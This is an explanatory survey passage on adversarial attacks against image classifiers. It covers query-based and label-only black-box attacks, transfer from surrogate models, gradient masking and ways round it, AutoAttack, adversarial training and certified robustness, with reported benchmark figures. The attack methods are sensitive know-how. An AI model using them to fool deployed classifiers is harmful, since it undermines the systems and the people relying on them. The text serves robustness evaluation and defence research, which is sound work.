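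The search depends only on which of two images has the smaller margin. Misleading derivatives can't affect it, so it is a useful check on gradient-based attacks. But if rounding makes the two outputs equal, the attack rejects the change. If the model returned only labels, the attack would have no margins to compare until it succeeded.

Independent random changes to the pixels mostly cancel, as earlier sections showed. Changes in the shape of stripes or squares cancel less because a convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of changed pixels, a square fully covers a small filter in the most positions. For example, if 36 pixels change and the filter is 3 by 3, a 6-by-6 square fully covers the filter in 16 positions, compared with 14 for a 4-by-9 rectangle and 10 for a 3-by-12 rectangle.

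They tested these choices on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per colour, and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26.

On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the photographs. Query counts this low reflect both the fragility of ordinary networks at this budget and the quality of the search. Robust networks took far more queries to fool. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the attack lowered the best known robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%, but used up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries for each digit.

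### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label reveals most at the decision boundary, where a tiny step can change it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built their attack on this fact. An untargeted attack starts by blending the original image with noise until the model misclassifies it, then repeats three operations:

- A binary search between the misclassified image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary, on the wrong side.
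- The attack takes tiny steps in random directions from that point and queries the label after each. It averages the directions, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and those that give the correct label as negative.
- It moves along this average, halving the step until the model still misclassifies the result.

In the four-number classifier, a small step along (1, −1, 1, 1) from the boundary widens the gap between the logits, so the model gives the correct label. The attack therefore counts the direction as negative and records its opposite, (−1, 1, −1, −1). These signs match the ones NES found using probabilities, but this attack does not find the size of the slope.

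Losing the size makes the gradient estimate only slightly worse. For random directions at a point exactly on a smooth boundary, it multiplies the estimate's cosine with the gradient by about 0.8, which an attacker can offset by using 1.57 times as many directions. Each direction also takes one query, while NES uses two. Most of the disadvantage of seeing only labels must therefore come from having to find the boundary and return to it after every move.

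Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected direction approaches the true gradient as the tiny steps shrink. They set each step's length to the current distance from the original divided by the number of inputs. In practice the binary search stops slightly off the boundary, so one label becomes more common than the other. Subtracting the average label reduces the resulting noise.

The HopSkipJump paper compared its attack with the earlier Boundary Attack, which tries random moves towards the original image and discards those that restore the correct label. HopSkipJump also uses the information from these rejected moves. The table gives the median Euclidean size of the perturbation for 100 ImageNet photographs classified by a ResNet-50.

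| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reaches targeted perturbations of size 0.96 on ImageNet, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. The targeted HopSkipJump attack did not come close to this size within 25,000 queries. The untargeted version reached about the same size after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but untargeted attacks are easier.

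### Comparing query counts

Query counts can be hard to compare because papers report them for different goals, outputs and networks. All the attacks below have a max-norm budget of about 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Output used | Goal | Network | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | All probabilities | Targeted | Inception v3 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES | Top probability | Targeted | Inception v3 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
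| NES with noisy copies | Label | Targeted | Inception v3 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| NES | Probabilities | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 1,632 (average) | 82.7% |
| Square Attack | All probabilities | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 73 (average) | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 50% |

The fourth row comes from *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025). Its figure for NES is a seventh of the first row's, mainly because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The paper reports a 100% success rate for its own attack within 3,500 queries, but with a slightly larger perturbation budget than the competing attacks had.

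The range for HopSkipJump comes from its median perturbation, which was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The median therefore fell within the budget somewhere between these two counts. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on the same type of network. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports a similar difference, with the strongest score-based attacks needing dozens of queries and attacks that see only labels needing thousands.

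### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker can also avoid queries by computing a perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they know, and then trying it on the target. Networks often share weaknesses because they learned from similar data.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how well this should succeed. Let g be the target's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. A Euclidean step of length ε along ĝ raises the target's loss by about

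ε × ‖g‖ × (the cosine of the angle between g and ĝ)

The cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers, since it equals 1 when the attacker has white-box access. The length ‖g‖ depends only on the target model, so a target with large gradients is vulnerable to transferred perturbations no matter which surrogate the attacker uses.

When an attack takes a signed step using a surrogate's gradient, each derivative whose sign matches the true gradient helps the attack, and each one whose sign differs hinders it. Suppose a surrogate for the four-number classifier has a gradient whose entries have the right relative sizes but the wrong sign for the second input. A signed step of 0.1 then reduces the gap between the logits only from 0.4 to 0.2, so the attack fails even though three of the four signs are right. The step would have to exceed 0.2, three times the 0.067 needed with the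 true gradient. Under the Euclidean norm, the step must be five times as long as with the true gradient, because the cosine between the two gradients is 0.2.

In high dimensions, even a surrogate gradient that is poorly aligned with the true gradient helps. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.0026 with the true gradient, so a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is about 39 times better aligned. NES would need about 3,000 queries at every step to reach the same cosine.

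Attackers can combine the two approaches. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe earlier work that estimates the target's gradient only within the space spanned by several surrogates' gradients. With ten surrogates, each estimate would take only 20 queries, though Andriushchenko and colleagues caution that such query counts leave out the work of training the surrogates.

Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the target. Perturbations transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. Simpler, more strongly regularised models were usually better surrogates. A complex model's loss can change a lot with its training data, so a perturbation computed on such a surrogate may exploit a peak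 that the target's loss does not have.

Their formula is a first-order approximation that predicts a rise in the loss rather than a wrong answer. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary can easily fall short of the target model's boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore looked for the perturbation within the budget that made the surrogate most confident in a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for the same purpose, which continues the search until the target class's logit exceeds all others by a chosen margin.

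*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) gives a simple example of failed transfer. The data form three bell-shaped clusters, and the attacks change a sample through a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The transferred perturbation crossed the surrogate's boundary but often stopped short of the target's, and it fooled the target in 29 of 100 runs. An attack that estimated the target's gradient from eight queries per step succeeded in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. Two new attacks, which steered the denoising, succeeded in 49% and 100% of runs.

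The 29% figure depends on how the surrogate differs from the target in this toy problem, so it does not predict the rate for trained networks. Measured transfer rates range from under 1% for Nakkiran's specially constructed perturbations to 98% in some of Stevinson and colleagues' small networks. Targeted attacks transfer less reliably than untargeted ones, as Ilyas and colleagues note, because both models must make the same mistake. A failed transfer attack is therefore very weak evidence that the target is robust.

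### Sensitive directions from a forward pass

An attacker with access to the weights can find sensitive directions without differentiating the loss. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) does this for ReLU networks using only the values each layer computes in an ordinary forward pass.

Their method rewrites ReLU as removing a single direction from a layer's values. For example, if the values before ReLU are z = (1, −3, −4), subtracting their absolute values gives (0, −6, −8), which becomes v = (0, −0.6, −0.8) when rescaled to length one. The dot product of v and z is 5, and z − 5v = (1, 0, 0), which is the output of ReLU. Multiplying v by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and the earlier ones gives a direction in the input space. Each hidden layer contributes one such direction.

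These multiplications resemble a backward pass, but they start from v instead of the loss and ignore which units are on in the layers between. They produce a small set of directions in which the network may be sensitive. The set does not include the exact gradient, and the calculation never uses the correct label.

Johnson and Rim tested the directions on MNIST, using adversarial perturbations that succeeded on 28.01% of digits. Removing the components along these directions lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. A handful of directions therefore accounted for much of the perturbations' effect. Removing a component also shortens a perturbation, which may explain part of the drop.

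They then trained networks to respond less along these directions. The resulting networks were as robust as networks trained with three-step PGD for perturbations up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length. They matched networks trained with 40-step PGD only up to 1.2%, but training them took 8.7 times less computation. Above these limits, PGD training worked better, probably because larger perturbations switch hidden units on or off and the directions no longer describe the network. The method needs the weights, so a black-box attacker could apply it only to a surrogate model.

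## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) stress in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A measured robust accuracy of 60% therefore means the true figure is 60% or less.

Running several attacks tightens this limit if the tester counts an image as a failure whenever any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same. Each attack alone gives a limit of 60%, but together they fool the model on 50 images, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

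### How a defence hides the gradient

A search often fails because of gradient masking, a state in which the model's gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone designed a defence, and describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
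- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left at the end.

A shattered gradient can make a model look robust when it isn't. Suppose the earlier classifier with four inputs rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it. Tiny changes to the inputs almost never alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving each input by 0.06 in the direction of the sign of the unrounded classifier's gradient turns (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.56), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and changes the answer. Without rounding, the step had to exceed 0.067, so the defence has made this input slightly easier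 to attack.

Each kind of masking requires a different change to the attack. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth function in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In the rounding example, the substitute is the function that leaves its input unchanged, which restores the original gradient. The substitute must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

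When gradients are stochastic, the attacker averages them over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose one derivative is 0.1 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 25 draws raises this to 69%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

Vanishing gradients often arise when a defence runs a long loop that moves the input to a "cleaner" image. The attacker can get around this by restricting the search to images that the loop would leave unchanged. To do so, the attacker writes the image as a differentiable function of other variables and adjusts those variables, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

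### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these repairs on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They took the nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The table shows four of the six.

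| Defence | Type of gradient | Accuracy under the defenders' own attacks | Accuracy under the repaired attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean images | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
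| PixelDefend, which moves an image to a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

In the original paper on random resizing, an attack over many random choices was dismissed as "computationally impossible", but averaging over those choices was enough to defeat the defence. Another defence, which randomly switches off hidden units, had been tested only against attacks that take a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to zero.

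The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest one a generative model can produce. The attack fooled it on 45% of digits. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore came from its imperfect search for the closest digit.

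Both defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients trained on adversarial examples. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.031.

### Warning signs

A tester can often detect masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the gradient-based attack is working:

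- A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack. With white-box access, many steps should do at least as well as one, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has, and the gradients as well.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still available.
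- An unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero, although the attacker could replace the whole image.

A finite budget is enough for the last check. With pixels between 0 and 1, a max-norm budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all these identical images the same label, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. For 32×32 colour photographs, a Euclidean budget of 27.7 has the same effect.

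Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. Before anyone broke the defense, the greater success of this black-box attack was a sign that the white-box attack was failing. The repaired attack lowered accuracy to 30%.

Such a sign proves that the attack is weak, but not that the defence caused the weakness. Steps that are too small can also make a multi-step attack do worse than a single-step attack, as in the earlier tests on network-security data. A tester should fix the attack and then measure again.

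### A defence that passed the checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case of masking, but later papers began to treat their absence as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

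Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image classifiers with and without the noise. They then attacked both kinds of classifier with ten-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, first using ordinary gradients and then averaged ones.

| Network | Without noise | With noise, ordinary gradients | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

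The noise seemed to add almost ten points to ResNet-50's robust accuracy but actually removed more than six. The same reversal occurred in all 16 versions tested. The defence probably passed the checks because its noise weakened the gradient-based attacks without stopping them. The attacks still succeeded more often with larger budgets, and multi-step attacks still outperformed single-step ones.

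The noise lowered the network's robust accuracy from 50.94% to 44.50%. The comparison with the same network without noise was essential because 44.50% looks respectable on its own.

### AutoAttack

Many weak evaluations come from testers who choose attacks and settings themselves. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds:

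- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted ratio loss, for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, against nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For the 49 models without randomness, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. For randomised defences, they averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine of these models, and by more than 10 points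 for seven.

The individual results show why it is better to use four attacks than one. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of the models, each named after the paper that proposed it.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Targeted ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and others, 2018 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
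| Pang and others, 2020 | 89.48% | 0% | 0% | 35.82% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Chan and others, 2020 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and others, 2020 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The model from Pang and others would look almost unbreakable to a tester who used only cross-entropy. On the model from Xiao and others, the black-box Square Attack beat all three white-box attacks, which is one of the warning signs. The white-box attacks still succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed, so the combined score is lower than Square Attack's alone. The targeted ratio loss was the most reliable single choice, scoring within 12 points of the best attack on every model.

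Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its settings are fixed, so it may fail against a new defence that contains an operation none of its four attacks handles well. Athalye and colleagues ask for an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

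### Automating the tester

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of this checking. It screens a model for masking before the main attacks, for example by comparing white-box and black-box results and flagging a discrepancy above 0.15. The threshold keeps chance differences from being flagged, but it can also miss real failures. If a black-box attack beats the white-box one by ten percentage points, the difference is not flagged, even though the white-box attack has missed many adversarial examples.

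Designing an adaptive attack is harder to automate, because someone has to read the defence and find the step that blocks the gradient. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this. The agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 13% probably understates what current ones can do.

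### Classifiers trained by trial and error

Two claims from 2026 illustrate the warning signs. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the network guesses a class and receives a reward if the guess is right. Half of these guesses are random. The table compares such a network with an ordinary one of the same six-layer design on CIFAR-10.

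| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD examples computed on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| AutoAttack, including Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |

Reinforcement learning seems to improve accuracy under PGD by 50 points. However, accuracy is 55.77% under PGD, a white-box attack, and only 8.29% on examples transferred from the ordinary network, so the black-box attack is much stronger. Accuracy under PGD also falls only from 74.98% to 55.77% when the budget grows 28-fold, from 0.25 to 7.0.

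The attack also looks weak. Under the same PGD attack, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7.0. In Finlay and colleagues' tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was already down to 46.0% at a budget of 0.1. Zou and colleagues attribute ResNet-18's score to smoother representations in deeper networks, but a failing attack is a more likely explanation. One possible cause is that attack code often sets a minimum for the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero, so tiny gradients produce tiny steps. This would also fit Zou and colleagues' finding that the advantage almost disappeared under the max norm, where a signed step ignores the size of each derivative.

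Zou and colleagues accept that adversarial examples remain near the inputs and that reinforcement learning only makes them harder to find. They still call this a practical benefit, since an attacker has to go beyond standard PGD. But the attacker only needs to train an ordinary network on the same data and transfer that network's adversarial examples to the target model.

Their second result holds up better. With adversarial training added to both methods, the network trained by reinforcement learning kept 32.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the ordinary one kept 19.55%. The gain persisted under both Auto-PGD and Square Attack, so masking probably doesn't explain all of it. However, the reinforcement-learned networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for only 100. A fair comparison would give both the same number of passes.

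### An intrusion detector without a defence

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, studied networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. After testing about 2,200 configurations, they recommend one hidden layer, about 30 input features and ReLU units. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this model, and more than half the time against deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training.

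Two of the warning signs are absent, since larger budgets raised the success rate and multi-step attacks generally beat one-step attacks. But all three attacks in the study follow the gradient of the model under test, so they don't test whether a black-box attack would do better. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU over smoother units to gradient masking, because a ReLU unit that is off passes back a derivative of zero. If they are right, this part of the advantage may disappear under an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients.

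It also undermines their argument that a model which survives white-box attacks must be even safer in practice, where attackers know less. When gradients are masked, an attacker without access to them can do better than a white-box attacker, as the transferred examples did against the reinforcement-learned classifier.

Some of the benefit could be real. The deeper networks used all 123 features, and a signed step has more effect when it can change more inputs. Running Square Attack, or transferring examples from a network with smoother units, would help distinguish this effect from masking.

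### What the path of an attack reveals

Some researchers look for signs of robustness in the attack's progress, such as how fast the loss rises or how much the gradient turns. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) compared small networks trained on adversarial examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with max-norm budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
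|---|---|---|
| Average loss after 20 steps of PGD, and its counterpart | 0.388 or 0.440 | 0.388 or 0.440 |
| Cosine between successive gradients, first step | 0.758 | 0.198 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |

The first row lists both networks' average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, in both columns because only their closeness matters here. Durgule contrasts these similar losses with the robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. But the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and the accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1 the networks are about equally robust, so one would expect similar losses. The study therefore shows that a loss curve at one budget doesn't predict robustness at another, which is a narrower conclusion than Durgule's.

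The gradient directions are more informative. The network trained at 0.2 had far less consistent gradients at the start of the attack, yet it was at least as robust at both budgets. Zou and colleagues' reinforcement-learned network also had inconsistent gradients, but it had almost no robustness of its own. Inconsistent gradients can therefore accompany either real robustness or masking, and only stronger attacks can distinguish the two.

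### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training has held up best under these tests. Instead of the average loss on the training inputs, it minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, the trainer holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as PGD to find δ. It then holds δ fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using x + δ as the input.

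Danskin's theorem justifies the second half of this procedure, even though the worst δ depends on the weights. If the loss is smooth in the weights and only one δ is worst, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient with that δ held fixed. Changing the weights slightly moves the worst δ, but the loss is already at its maximum over δ, so the move has no first-order effect on the loss.

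Suppose the loss is wδ − δ², with one weight w and δ between −1 and 1. At w = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 0.5, and the loss is 0.25. With δ held at 0.5, the derivative with respect to w is 0.5, so lowering w to 0.9 should reduce the loss to 0.20. The worst perturbation then moves to 0.45, and the true worst-case loss is 0.2025. The error of 0.0025 is proportional to the square of the change in w.

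The theorem assumes that the attack has found the worst δ, and PGD can't guarantee this for a deep network. If the attack is weak, training can lower the loss at the perturbations it finds without lowering it at the worst ones. This probably happened with thermometer encoding. Its developers trained against an attack that handled the encoding badly, and the network had 30% robust accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

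### Current scores

The leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, the top model correctly classifies 93.68% of unperturbed images and 73.71% of attacked ones. It is a large convolutional network whose training included 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the best score has risen by almost 30 points.

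Progress on this leaderboard seems to have slowed. The top model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in the same category, none published after 2024.

The second-place model, MeanSparse, shows why the leaderboard accepts attacks other than AutoAttack. It is the top model with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smoother one in the backward pass lowered this to 73.10%, below the top model's score. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% for the leading model.

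### Guarantees instead of attacks

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the model's answer. The proof doesn't depend on searching for adversarial examples, so gradient masking can't inflate the certified size.

The simplest certificate uses the Lipschitz constant of the margin. If this constant is L, a perturbation of size r can lower the margin m by at most L·r. The answer therefore can't change within the radius

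guaranteed radius = m / L

For the classifier with four inputs, this gives 0.126 under the Euclidean norm, the same as the earlier estimate of the distance to the boundary. That estimate used the slope at the input, whereas a certificate needs the steepest slope anywhere within the radius. The two slopes are equal here because the classifier is linear.

The exact constant of a deep network is hard to compute. Luo and colleagues prove that it is at most the product of the layers' constants, but this product can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100. Together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is 100 times smaller than the true constant would allow. Designers of certified networks therefore often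 build every layer with a constant of 1, which limits what the network can learn.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the layers. It adds bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning class has probability p under the noise, with p above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer can't change within a Euclidean radius of

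σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap so much that no classifier can label the two groups very differently.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the tester estimates a lower bound from samples. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction.

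Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A max-norm budget of 8/255 on a photograph 32 pixels square allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A radius that large requires noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 0.46, almost half the pixel range, and few photographs remain recognisable with that much noise.

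### The gap between certificates and attacks

A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, so the true value lies between them. On MNIST, the gap can be very small. Croce and Hein report a network with a certified accuracy of at least 93.32% at a max-norm budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided.

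The gap is much wider on photographs. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certificates could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, using a network whose units all have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best measured score at that budget is now 73.71%, about 34 points higher, though newer certificates may have narrowed the gap.

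These two figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the same true value. The certified network may resist attacks on many more images than its certificate covers, and a better attack could still lower the other network's 73.71%. A user who needs a guarantee must currently accept a much lower figure on photographs, and usually lower accuracy on unperturbed images too.
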